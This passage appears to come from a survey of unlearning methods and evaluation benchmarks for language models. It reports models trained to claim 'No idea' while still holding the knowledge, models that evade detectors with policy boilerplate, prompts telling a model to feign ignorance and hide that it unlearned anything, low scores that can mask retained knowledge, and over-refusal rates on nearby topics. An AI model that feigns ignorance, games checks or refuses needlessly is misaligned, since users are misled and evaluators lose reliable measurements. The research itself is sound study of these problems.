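$X$ is a subject, such as the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, $R$ is a relation, such as "born in", and $Y$ is the answer. $H$ is the entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers and low when it favors one. The unlearned model should be about as uncertain as a model trained on the data $D$ without the fact $F$. Teaching the model that Wattenbach was born in Berlin only moves probability from one answer to another, and the link to his real birthplace, Rantzau, may survive. A model obfuscated this way might answer "Berlin" to an open question but still say yes to "Was he born in Rantzau?"

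Their own method, DF-MCQ, flattens the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. The model writes 20 passages about the person to forget, and a language model turns these into 300 to 400 questions. Nobody needs to know the right answers, because training pushes the model towards equal probability for every option. With $C$ options and answer probabilities $P$, the loss on one question is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, \text{flat}) = \log C - H(P),$$

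which is zero when the model has no preference. A matching loss keeps its answers about 100 celebrities close to the original model's, so that it doesn't learn to shrug at every question.

Although the method trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model only on multiple-choice letters, the model declined 92.72% of open questions about the forgotten people, typically by saying that it couldn't find any information. This was partly by design, because Sun and colleagues asked the model for a passage about the person after each round of training and adjusted the learning rate so that it would decline. The result shows that flattening can produce abstention, but not that a model will abstain whenever it loses knowledge.

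A flat distribution also isn't the same as ignorance, as Cong and colleagues' analysis implies. Someone who has never heard of Wattenbach would still guess from his name that he was more likely born in Germany than in Peru, so flattening the distribution removes some legitimate inference along with the fact.

Replacing forgotten content with falsehoods does more obvious harm. Sun and colleagues compared DF-MCQ with WHP+, a method derived from the Harry Potter method that trains the model to attach other people's details to the forgotten person's name. The WHP+ model generated claims that the Florentine writer Benedetto Varchi was born in New York City and that Wattenbach had been Chancellor of Germany. It also placed the village of Rantzau in New York State, although geography was not an unlearning target.

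Ye and colleagues also measured how far this tendency to invent things spreads, using HaluEval, a benchmark for hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact). A Llama 3 model with eight billion weights scored 0.708 before unlearning, where higher means fewer hallucinations. Its score fell to 0.382 after plain training on substitute facts and to 0.657 after gradient ascent. Two refusal methods raised it to 0.851 and 0.918, but Ye and colleagues suspect that the benchmark simply gives higher scores to models that refuse too often. On a Mistral model, the same refusal methods lowered the score somewhat.

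Making the false training passages consistent with one another helps a little. Ye and colleagues compared the weight changes that different passages would cause, and found that these conflicted in nearly half of the pairs of invented passages but in fewer than 10% of the pairs of true ones. When they gave each person a single consistent false biography, the conflicts almost vanished and accuracy on the facts to be forgotten fell from 0.488 to 0.376. Accuracy on the facts the model should have kept changed little, but it was still only 0.566, compared with 0.921 for the untouched model. Mixing in even 10% of inconsistent passages removed the benefit.

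Replacing forgotten content with false facts seems a poor default for any system that people use to look things up. False facts conceal the deletion, but someone who asks a company to erase their data is unlikely to want a false biography in exchange. Ye and colleagues also argue that a developer can partly repair excessive refusal with further training, whereas a general tendency to fabricate is much harder to fix.

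### The case for gibberish

Flattening the choice among four birthplaces still yields a birthplace. Flattening the choice among all the tokens in the vocabulary yields nonsense, and some researchers defend this. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, train a model with the loss

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\ \tau \log V - H(p_t)\big),$$

where $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, $p_t$ is the model's prediction at position $t$ of a forget text with $N$ tokens, and $\tau$ is a chosen fraction. A completely flat prediction has entropy $\log V$. Once a prediction reaches the fraction $\tau$ of that maximum, the loss for that token is zero and training leaves it alone. This avoids the endless pushing that makes gradient ascent so destructive.

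When asked who the police arrested for the murders in a Harry Potter book, one BLADE model answered "197". Another gave the gender of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, an invented author from the TOFU benchmark, as "yourselvesilden". The same models stayed fluent on other subjects. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues argue that a plausible wrong answer may mislead someone, while obvious nonsense makes it clear that the knowledge is missing. A developer could also replace the nonsense with "I don't know" before the user sees it.

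This is a fair point against confident falsehoods, but the nonsense isn't always obvious. Someone who asks how many people attended an event could easily mistake "197" for a real answer.

BLADE also makes correct answers much less likely than they would be if the model had never seen the forgotten content. A model that had never read about Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti could still guess that someone called Basil is male. In one TOFU test, a model retrained without the forgotten authors gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.166, while the BLADE model gave them 0.002. The benchmark's combined score rewards low probability, so BLADE scored 0.808 and the retrained model 0.655, which is the kind of misranking that Yoon and colleagues warn about. BLADE's nonsense answers don't prove that the knowledge was removed either, since its models' combined scores fell by 69% on average when the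 researchers fine-tuned them on the forget set.

### Erasing first and refusing afterwards

Another approach is to erase as much of the knowledge as possible, then have the model give a readable refusal in place of whatever it would have said. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishable Deletion* that both steps are needed. If a method only lowers the probability of particular answers, the freed probability can shift to any other output, which is how gibberish and hallucinations arise. Refusal alone leaves the knowledge in the model, where an attacker could extract it.

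To connect the two, they use a quantity called free energy:

$$E = -T \log \sum_{v} e^{z_v/T},$$

where $z_v$ is the model's score for token $v$ and $T$ is a constant. Strong scores for some continuation give low energy, which Yang and colleagues read as a sign that the model has an answer. They train the model so that questions about forgotten content produce high energy and other questions low energy. When the model is in use, energy beyond a threshold triggers a refusal. They report average gains over earlier methods of 24.57% on Llama models and 33.27% on Qwen models, across three benchmarks.

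It makes sense to use both the threshold and training. An ordinary user gets a clear refusal, and an attacker who disables the threshold finds that training has already weakened the model's knowledge. But energy is a doubtful measure of how much knowledge is left. If every token's score drops by 10, the energy rises by 10 and the probabilities stay the same. A model could therefore cross the threshold with its answer intact, so high energy works better as a trigger for the refusal than as evidence of erasure.

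### Training a model to say "No idea"

In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) train the model to abstain directly, without a threshold. Their method, JensUn, replaces each answer to be forgotten with "No idea", repeated to the length of the original answer. They prefer a fixed phrase because methods that only push the model away from the true answer tend to make it produce random tokens or hallucinations.

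Refusal training normally does a lot of damage early on, because the original model almost never says "No idea" and the training has to drag it there. JensUn softens this with a different loss, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the model's prediction and the target phrase with the average of the two. If the model gives the next target token a probability of $q$, the size of the push on its scores is

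$$2(1-q) \quad\text{for the usual loss, and}\quad q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q} \quad\text{for JensUn.}$$

At $q = 0.001$, these are about 2 and 0.007. JensUn therefore makes very small updates at first, while a similar loss on other questions preserves the rest of the model's behavior.

Singh and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions about five lesser-known historical subjects, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars, fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on every rewording of the question. By this measure, a three-billion-parameter Llama model knew 76% of the answers before unlearning and none afterwards. On general requests, an AI judge preferred the unlearned model's replies about as often as the original model's. With the usual loss and the same target phrase, the model still knew 1% of the answers, and its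 general replies became noticeably worse.

The obvious danger is that "No idea" spreads. Singh and colleagues put 400 questions on neighboring subjects to the model, each in ten wordings, and 4.2% of the 4,000 replies were refusals or broken repetitions of refusal words. The rate depended heavily on the subject:

| Neighboring subject | Rate of over-refusal |
|---|---|
| Space missions | 0.5% |
| Eruptions and earthquakes | 0.9% |
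| Subjects close to the Salem trials | 2.8% |
| Subjects close to the Cod Wars | 9.0% |

For 88.2% of the questions, no wording produced a refusal, so a user who gets one by mistake can often get an answer by rephrasing. "Don't know that" worked about as well as "No idea" for forgetting, though the judge rated the model's general replies slightly lower.

The answer "No idea" is honest only if the model has lost the knowledge, but JensUn trains the model to give that answer whether or not it has. An open refusal such as "I can't discuss that" is honest even if the knowledge remains, because it makes no claim about what the model knows.

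### Evasion that scores as forgetting

A developer can also let the model find its own way of not answering by rewarding whatever seems to work. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez, 2026) does this with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The questions come from RWKU, a benchmark about famous people.

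They wanted the model to do more than withhold facts. If a question allows a useful reply about the broader topic that gives nothing away, they think the model should provide one. They compared four rewards, which favored:

- answers without words from a list of forbidden terms
- answers that avoided both the forbidden terms and refusals
- answers that a language model judged useful on the broader topic and free of leaks
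- refusals

All four rewards lowered the benchmark's forget score in three-billion-parameter Qwen models. The researchers then gave the models new questions and used a separate AI judge to label the answers. The table gives median results for three of the rewards. An answer can receive several labels, and "avoidance" includes changing the subject.

| Reward | Change in forget score | Useful on the broader topic | Leaks in meaning | Refusal or avoidance |
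|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forbidden terms | −0.316 | 60.0% | 32.5% | 73.3% |
| No forbidden terms or refusals | −0.217 | 95.0% | 45.0% | 32.5% |
| Refusals | −0.261 | 6.7% | 0% | 100% |

The word-list reward lowered the forget score more than the refusal reward did, but about a third of its answers still revealed the knowledge in different wording. In the two smallest models, the same reward led to refusal or avoidance almost every time. Some models rewarded for not refusing learned to recite boilerplate about AI policy, which the automatic refusal detector missed but the separate judge classified as evasion. Someone looking only at the benchmark would have concluded that the models had forgotten the content in all of these cases.

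The reward based on the judge's opinion did best. At every model size, a median of at least 98% of answers were useful on the broader topic, and a median of no more than about 3% leaked. But Balbastre and colleagues had first trained the models to give broad answers. Without that step, hardly any of the larger models learned from this reward, because they almost never produced a broad answer that could be rewarded.

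Broad answers keep an assistant useful, but users may not realize that the model is withholding information if, for example, they ask where a novelist was born and get a paragraph about American horror fiction. A short statement that the model can't give the birthplace would fix this, though it would make the unlearning less secret.

### When a refusal gives away the secret

A refusal can reveal the information it is meant to protect. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, consider a clinical assistant made to forget that a particular patient received HIV treatment. If the assistant answers questions about other patients normally but refuses to discuss this one, the refusal points to the connection. A legal assistant that avoids questions about just two companies could expose a planned takeover in the same way.

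Au and colleagues showed that, in practice, a model can reveal which subjects it has forgotten even if its replies contain none of the forgotten answers. They used only the model's written replies and examples of questions it still answered. They identified the forgotten subject every time across three unlearning methods and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten questions. The usual measures of forgetting didn't predict which models would be vulnerable.

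The risk of revealing a deletion is a strong argument against conspicuous refusals, but a much weaker one against honest abstention. A refusal reveals the deletion when it differs from the model's other replies. If an assistant says "I don't have information about that person" for every private individual it doesn't know, saying the same about a forgotten patient reveals little, and it is true if the removal worked. Falsehoods would also hide the deletion, but they would mislead everyone who believes them. Gibberish would be even easier to spot than a refusal.

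Consistency is harder when the model retains a lot of information about the subject. If a legal assistant discusses every aspect of a company except one deal, its refusal will stand out, however polite. The developer could make it decline questions about all unannounced deals, including ones it has no information about, which protects the secret but makes the assistant less useful. Over-refusal doesn't conceal the forgotten subject as well if it is uneven. JensUn's over-refusal rate is 9.0% for topics near the Cod Wars and 0.5% for space missions, which hints at where the forgotten material lies.

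Revealing that content was deleted matters more when the deletion is meant to be secret. A company that openly refuses to help with weapons loses nothing if its model's refusals reveal that policy, and a clear refusal keeps legitimate users from getting a wrong answer. The same is true of a publisher's well-known novels. When asked about a patient whose medical history was deleted, the model should respond as it would about someone who was never in its training data, and testers should check that nobody can tell the two responses apart.

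## Scores from likelihoods, multiple-choice questions and free text

Most tests of unlearning ask a model plain questions and score the result. The score can be based on the probability the model gives to the right answer, the letter it picks from a list of options, or the text it writes. These scores take little compute, but they often support conflicting conclusions about the same model.

### The probability of the right answer

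The best-known benchmark for likelihood scores is *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), for which GPT-4 invented 200 authors and wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each. A developer fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs, then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The invented authors appear nowhere else, so a tester can make a retrained reference with little compute by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the model on the remaining authors.

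The simplest likelihood score is the probability of the right answer $a$ to a question $q$, adjusted for the answer's length $|a|$ in tokens:

$$P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}.$$

One TOFU answer reads "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." Most of the words in that sentence don't reveal her genre. Suppose the answer had ten tokens, only one of which identified the genre, and the model gave that token a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.95 each. The score, which is the geometric mean of these probabilities, would be 0.94. If unlearning cut the genre token's probability to 0.01, the score would still be 0.60, although the model would almost never give the right genre.

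Plain probabilities also vary by chance from one retrained model to the next, so Maini and colleagues' truth ratio compares right answers with wrong ones:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat a \in \mathcal{A}} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

Here $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the right answer, used because training may have inflated the probability of the original wording. $\mathcal{A}$ is a set of five wrong answers in the same style, such as "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Romance."

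If the paraphrased right answer scores 0.40 and the wrong answers score 0.10, 0.05, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, the wrong answers average 0.04. The truth ratio is then 0.04 / 0.40 = 0.1, and the model clearly favors the right answer. If refusal training made all six scores a hundred times smaller, the ratio would still be 0.1, but the plain probability would make forgetting look almost complete. If only the right answer's score fell, to 0.04, the ratio would be 1 and the model would have no preference. At 0.004, the ratio would be 10, so the model would be avoiding the right answer.

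*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) reports that the TOFU team confirmed the formula's numerator should be a geometric mean, although their paper printed an arithmetic one. Using the geometric mean changes the ratio in the example from 0.10 to 0.07.

TOFU compares the unlearned model's truth ratios on all the forgotten questions with those of the retrained reference, rather than setting a passing value for any single ratio. It uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The test's p-value is the "forget quality", and a low value means that the test detects a difference between the models.

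In 2024, none of Maini and colleagues' four baseline methods reached a forget quality of 0.05 when forgetting two authors. With more authors to forget, the models that scored well were unusable. Within months, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 for two authors. This was a big improvement, but a high p-value doesn't prove that two models are the same. Two authors supply only 40 questions, and a test on so small a sample can easily miss a difference.

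*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the retrained reference matters. It compared eight methods on TOFU, combining measures of forgetting, privacy and general usefulness into one score. Gradient difference scored 0.97 for forgetting, while the retrained model scored only 0.31. Overshooting the retrained model by this much ruined its privacy score and left it with an overall score of 0.009. SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, came first with 0.53, just ahead of RMU at 0.52, and the retrained model scored 0.58. Dorna and colleagues warn that other ways of combining the measures produce very different rankings. Yoon and colleagues complain that several later studies use TOFU without the retrained model and so lose the best part of the benchmark.

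### Multiple choice and the 25% line

Dangerous knowledge has no retrained reference model to compare with, so researchers mostly use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 questions that cost over $200,000 to develop, though *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports that the public release has 3,668.

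Publishing dangerous questions would defeat the purpose, so the experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material or is closely related to it. They removed 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to release. Models scored about the same on this private set as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the public questions can stand in for the private ones.

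Each question has four options. The tester compares the scores the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D as its next token and takes the highest-scoring letter as its answer. Random guessing should get 25%. In 2024, an early version of RMU cut the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, from 65.5% to 29.3%. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Researchers still measure progress this way. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, presents a newer method that leaves models with lower biology and cybersecurity scores than RMU does.

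Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. That inference is reasonable for an ordinary model, but much less so for one that a developer has trained to do badly on the subject. A model that always answers "D" will score about 25% however much biology it knows. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) compared the letter a model writes with the letter it assigns the highest probability, and found that badly formatted answers explained the low accuracy of some unlearned models, but not all. With ELM, a method that trains a model to write as a novice would, answers were properly formatted 90% of the time, but only about 30% were right.

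Scores well below 25% are more suspicious than scores near it. Luck can account for small gaps, since guessing on 400 questions gives a score between about 21% and 29% in roughly 95% of tests. But a model that scores 5% picks the right answers far less often than guessing would, so it must still hold information about them, as in Deeb and Roger's example of flipped answers. If a model never picks the right option, an attacker can rule out its choice and guess among the other three, which raises the odds from 25% to 33%. If the model always ranks the right option last, the attacker can get every question right by choosing the lowest-ranked option.

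Testers can check for this by looking at the whole ranking of answer options. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) did so for a model that handles images and text, recording how often the right answer ranked first and how often it ranked last. The rankings on the forget set stayed close to chance under the paper's proposed method. Sun and colleagues also measure the entropy over the options, which shows whether the model is indifferent or confidently choosing a wrong answer.

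Adding an "I don't know" option to multiple-choice questions can introduce position bias. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) found that models unlearned with gradient ascent often chose this option when it always appeared in the same position, but the rate fell towards chance when the position varied. The models had apparently learned to choose a position on the list, and their choice had little to do with admitting ignorance.

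### Free text, word overlap and judges

People usually ask chatbots open questions, so it makes sense to score written answers too. The usual automatic score is ROUGE-L recall. It is the length of the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the model's answer and the reference answer, divided by the number of words in the reference.

Scoring an answer by the share of reference words it contains works badly when the reference is a full sentence. The wrong answer "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Romance" matches eight of the ten words in the reference and scores 0.8, while the correct answer "Historical fiction" scores 0.2. Maini and colleagues found that ordinary models that had never seen the TOFU authors scored 0.36 and 0.44, so a score near zero is lower than ignorance would produce. In *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, the baseline methods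 that scored far below the retrained model mostly produced nonsense.

ROUGE is more reliable when the answers are short, as they are in RWKU, whose questions cover 200 famous people. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, give the developer only a name, such as Stephen King, and no list of texts to forget. They then test the model with three kinds of question:

- 3,268 fill-in-the-blank items, made by deleting facts from sentences in Wikipedia
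- 2,879 direct questions, which reword and restructure the facts
- 6,984 adversarial questions of nine kinds, such as role play, other languages, and reverse questions that describe the person and ask for the name

The questions include only those that an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model could answer before unlearning. The table gives that model's ROUGE-L recall as a percentage. Lower scores suggest more forgetting.

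| Method | Blanks | Direct questions | Adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| Refusal training | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 |
| An instruction to act ignorant | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 |

Fill-in-the-blank tests showed that the model still had most of its knowledge after refusal training. It had learned to answer questions with "I do not know the answer", but a sentence with a gap in it didn't look enough like a question to trigger the refusal. Testing with direct questions alone would have suggested that the training had removed most of what the model knew.

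Many newer studies use another language model as a judge. One kind of judge decides whether the answer entails the reference, meaning that someone who read the answer would conclude that the reference is true. Under this test, "Romance" fails and "Historical fiction" passes, regardless of the surrounding words. *CiPO* (2026), which deals with models that reason in writing before they answer, also has a judge rate how strongly the reasoning hints at the forgotten fact, because a model could work out the fact in its reasoning and then leave it out of the final answer.

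### When the scores disagree

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, ran twelve unlearning methods on WMDP biology with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and scored each model on both multiple-choice and open questions. For open answers they used the share that entailed the reference answer. This table combines their results for NPO and RMU:

| Method | Multiple choice | Open answers that entail the right one | MMLU |
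|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 28% | 2% | 46% |
| RMU | 27% | 16% | 60% |

The original model's open answers entailed the correct one 70% of the time. NPO and RMU both score close to chance on multiple choice. On open questions, NPO appears much more thorough than RMU because its answers are incoherent, as Fan and colleagues found when they read the outputs. In one example, both models changed their multiple-choice answer from the correct B to D. When asked the same question without answer options, the RMU model produced a clumsy, irrelevant sentence, and the NPO model repeated "@nate" over and over.

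The models' scores for the answer letters help explain the difference. NPO had pushed the scores for A, B, C and D down to similarly low values, far below those for the gibberish tokens that the model generated instead. RMU had left the scores closer to the original model's but changed the ranking of the options. NPO also did far worse than RMU on open tests of general ability, which covered instruction following and school mathematics. Its 2% score therefore reflects damage to its general ability to generate text at least as much as a loss of biology knowledge.

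Methods that train a model to refuse looked worse on multiple choice than the others, probably because the tester takes the highest-scoring of the four letters as the answer, even if the model would otherwise have refused. On open questions, these methods varied widely. ELM's answers still entailed the correct one 38% of the time, compared with 7% for the strictest refusal method.

Fan and colleagues repeated the open scoring with a larger entailment model and again with GPT-4o-mini as judge. The numbers changed slightly (RMU's share ranged from 12% to 17%), but the broad pattern held. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on the quirks of one judge, though all three could make the same mistake.

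A more basic problem with the open scores is that they have no equivalent of the 25% chance level. RMU's 16% might reflect leftover knowledge or sensible guessing, and the two can't be distinguished without a comparison model that never learned the biology.

### Asking the same question many times

Most benchmarks use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. Deployed chatbots usually sample at random, so a user who asks again may get a different answer. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, score the most revealing of $k$ random answers. If $S_j$ is the score of the $j$-th answer, from 0 for no leak to 1 for a full one, then

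$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\Big].$$

When every answer scores either 0 or 1, this is the chance of at least one leak in $k$ tries. Suppose a model leaks a fact in 2% of its answers. Over 100 answers, the chance of at least one leak is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. A test that scored only the most likely answer would probably record no leak.

Reisizadeh and colleagues estimate the quantity by sampling $n = 200$ answers to each question. If $c$ of them leak, the estimate is

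$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ answers that contain a leak. With 4 leaks in 200 and $k = 10$, it comes to about 19%. They do this question by question and then average, which matters. If 2% of the questions always leaked and the rest never did, asking 100 times would leave the average at 2%.

These are their results on TOFU with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, scored by entailment:

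| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. The numbers don't really support such a strong claim. NPO's score climbs from 0.206 to 0.745, but the score of a retrained model that never saw the authors also climbs, from 0.169 to 0.622. Much of the apparent leakage must be lucky guessing, since the number of possible genres and professions is limited. The gap between NPO and the retrained model does count against NPO, because it grows from 0.04 to 0.12. BLUR-NPO leaks less than the retrained model throughout.

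One of their examples also shows this. The question, based on a news article, is which bus number will replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The retrained model hadn't seen the article, but it still produced the right answer, 669, in the most revealing of 64 tries.

The problem is worse for multiple choice, where Reisizadeh and colleagues also report the measure. A model that picked among four letters at random would have about a 94% chance of choosing the right one at least once in ten tries. The RMU model's rising multiple-choice score under repeated sampling is therefore very weak evidence that it kept the knowledge. Their open-ended test, in which the RMU model also leaked more as the number of samples grew, is more informative.

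Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. Many systems restrict sampling to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen value, called top-p. On TOFU, leakage rose sharply with more samples when top-p was 1.0, which allows every token, but barely rose when it was 0.2, even when other settings encouraged variety. Sampling one early word of a suppressed answer can be enough to reveal the whole answer, because the model then assigns high probability to the rest.

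RULE, the method that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, samples answers during training, adds the leaking answers to the forget set and trains again. Its score of 0.041 after 128 tries is a strong result for non-disclosure, but it is far below the 0.622 of a model that lacks the knowledge, so the RULE-trained model doesn't behave like one. RULE also uses automatic scores to choose its training examples, so the model has been trained on the kind of test it later passes.

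### Testing the tests

Dorna and colleagues tested whether the scores can be trusted. They trained 30 small models on the facts about 20 TOFU authors, in various formats and wordings, and 30 more on similar material without those facts. They call a score faithful if it separates the two groups, and they measure faithfulness as the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen model without it. A value of 0.5 is chance level.

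They then took roughly 400 unlearned models and checked whether each score was robust. One check stored the weights at lower precision, which shouldn't bring back knowledge that has gone. The other was a relearning test, to see whether an unlearned model's score recovered faster than a retrained model's. Four of the twelve scores they tested show the range:

| Score | Faithfulness | Robustness to lower precision | Robustness to relearning | Overall |
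|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

Extraction strength measures how little of an answer the tester has to supply before the model completes the rest exactly. It was the best measure overall, while the truth ratio was the most faithful. ROUGE scored 0.79, which is poor for such a common measure because it means ROUGE ranks about one pair of models in five in the wrong order.

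This work is valuable, and anyone proposing a new score should probably run the same tests on it. But the faithfulness test only compares models that learned the facts with models that never did. It doesn't include models that learned the facts and were then trained to hide them, which is the case that matters most for unlearning. The robustness checks partly make up for this, and the truth ratio looks much weaker on them. All of the tests use a single benchmark and a one-billion-parameter model.

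### Good scores from an unchanged model

In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tried to do well on unlearning benchmarks without any unlearning. They left the model's weights unchanged and added guardrails, which were either instructions in the prompt or filters on the model's inputs and outputs.

The seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model's familiarity score for Harry Potter halved when it was instructed to answer as if it had never known the books and not to mention that it had unlearned anything. Eldan and Russinovich's fine-tuning did better, and GPT-4 with the same instruction did better still. The instruction also cut the Llama model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 0.577 to 0.189.

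On TOFU, blocking any answer that contained a forgotten author's name stopped between 92% and 100% of the answers about those authors and none of the others. This worked because nearly every TOFU question names exactly one author, which is a weakness of the benchmark.

Their WMDP filter used a small model to classify whether each question would suit a general college exam. If a question would not, they prompted the main model to "give a random incorrect answer". SSD in the table is an unlearning method that shrinks selected weights.

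| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 63.7% | 44.0% | 45.8% | 58.1% |
| Filter | 47.5% | 37.4% | 35.3% | 56.6% |
| SSD | 50.2% | 35.0% | 33.8% | 40.7% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 45.8% | 57.1% |

The filter roughly matched SSD at forgetting and did much less damage. It fell far short of RMU on biology, so "comparable to fine-tuning" fits some methods but overstates how well the filter did against the best one. RMU's chemistry score didn't change because Li and colleagues never tried to unlearn chemistry. A model that knew more and followed instructions better might have done even better. With a perfect filter and perfect instruction-following, it would score 0%, which would require knowing the right answers in order to avoid them.

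RWKU's results call for the same caution. Instructing the model to act ignorant, which also changes no weights, produced the lowest scores of any method on Llama 3. It had much less effect on the smaller Phi-3, which suggests that the benchmark partly measured how well a model follows instructions.

Guardrails can still be useful. Thaker and colleagues assume a user who can reach the model only through a company's service and who asks honest questions, and a good filter may be enough for that user. But if a system with every fact still in its weights can earn a certain score, the same score can't show that another system has lost the facts. This applies to multiple-choice letters, written answers and judges' verdicts, however many samples the tester takes. Thaker and colleagues call for measures that can distinguish a guardrail from a change to the model, including ones that examine the weights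 directly.

Probabilities can help here, but only if the tester has access to the model behind the filter. With the name filter in place, most of the paraphrased correct answers in TOFU have zero probability because they contain the author's name, so the truth ratio involves dividing by zero. The filter does not change the truth ratio computed on the underlying model.

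## Tests of whether a forgotten fact can be deduced

Suppose a model no longer outputs Ottawa as the capital of Canada, however a tester words the question. It still outputs that the Canadian Parliament sits in Ottawa and that parliaments usually sit in capitals. A direct test would show complete forgetting, but any user could work out the capital from the other two facts.

If a model has been trained to forget that Ottawa is Canada's capital, researchers can check whether it still knows premises that imply this fact, such as where Parliament sits. They can also ask questions that normally require the fact, such as which province Canada's capital is in. A correct answer to one of these questions suggests that the model still uses the fact. Retained premises are much weaker evidence that the fact remains in the weights, because a model could have lost the fact and still know everything needed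 to deduce it.

### Deep and superficial unlearning

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, turned the backward test into a definition. Let $K$ be the set of facts the model knows before unlearning and $\mathcal{R}$ a set of rules for deriving new facts from old ones. The deductive closure $\Omega(K, \mathcal{R})$ contains everything in $K$, plus everything that follows from it by applying the rules as often as necessary. If the model loses the facts $U$ when a developer tries to remove a target fact $k$, the unlearning is deep when

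$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\ \mathcal{R}).$$

If the model loses $k$ itself but the remaining facts still imply it, the unlearning is superficial.

Their example is an invented family. Suppose a model knows four facts about it:

1. Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross (the target).
2. Camila's husband is Xavier Ross.
3. Wyatt's father is Xavier.
4. Xavier's wife is Camila.

Suppose also that there are two rules. The first is that if a woman's husband is someone's father, that person is her child. The second is that if a woman is a man's wife, he is her husband. Fact 1 follows from facts 2 and 3 by the first rule, and fact 2 follows from fact 4 by the second.

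| Facts lost | Does the target still follow? | Kind of unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes, from 2 and 3 | Superficial |
| 1 and 2 | Yes, because 4 restores 2 | Superficial |
| 1 and 3 | No | Deep and minimal |
| 1, 2 and 4 | No | Deep and minimal |
| All four | No | Deep, but not minimal |

Deep unlearning is minimal if restoring any one of the lost facts would make the target deducible again. The example has two minimal sets of lost facts, which differ in size. One includes the identity of Wyatt's father, and the other includes the marriage. If the model also knew that Wyatt's mother is Camila, every minimal set would have to include that fact, since it implies the target by itself.

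To score an unlearning method, Wu and colleagues find the minimal set $U^*$ that the method has come closest to removing:

$$\text{recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}.$$

A model that lost only facts 1 and 2 would have lost half of the set {1, 3} and two thirds of {1, 2, 4}, so its recall would be the larger share, 0.67. A second score, accuracy, is the share of facts outside the chosen set that the model still knows.

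It would be easy to read a recall of 0.67 as two-thirds success, but the target still follows from facts 3 and 4. In fact, any recall below 1 means that the target is still deducible. If the lost facts blocked every deduction, they would contain some minimal set in full, and recall would be 1. (Finding every minimal set can take too much computation, so Wu and colleagues search for a varied sample, which could make the measured recall slightly too low.)

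### Forgetting one fact about an invented family

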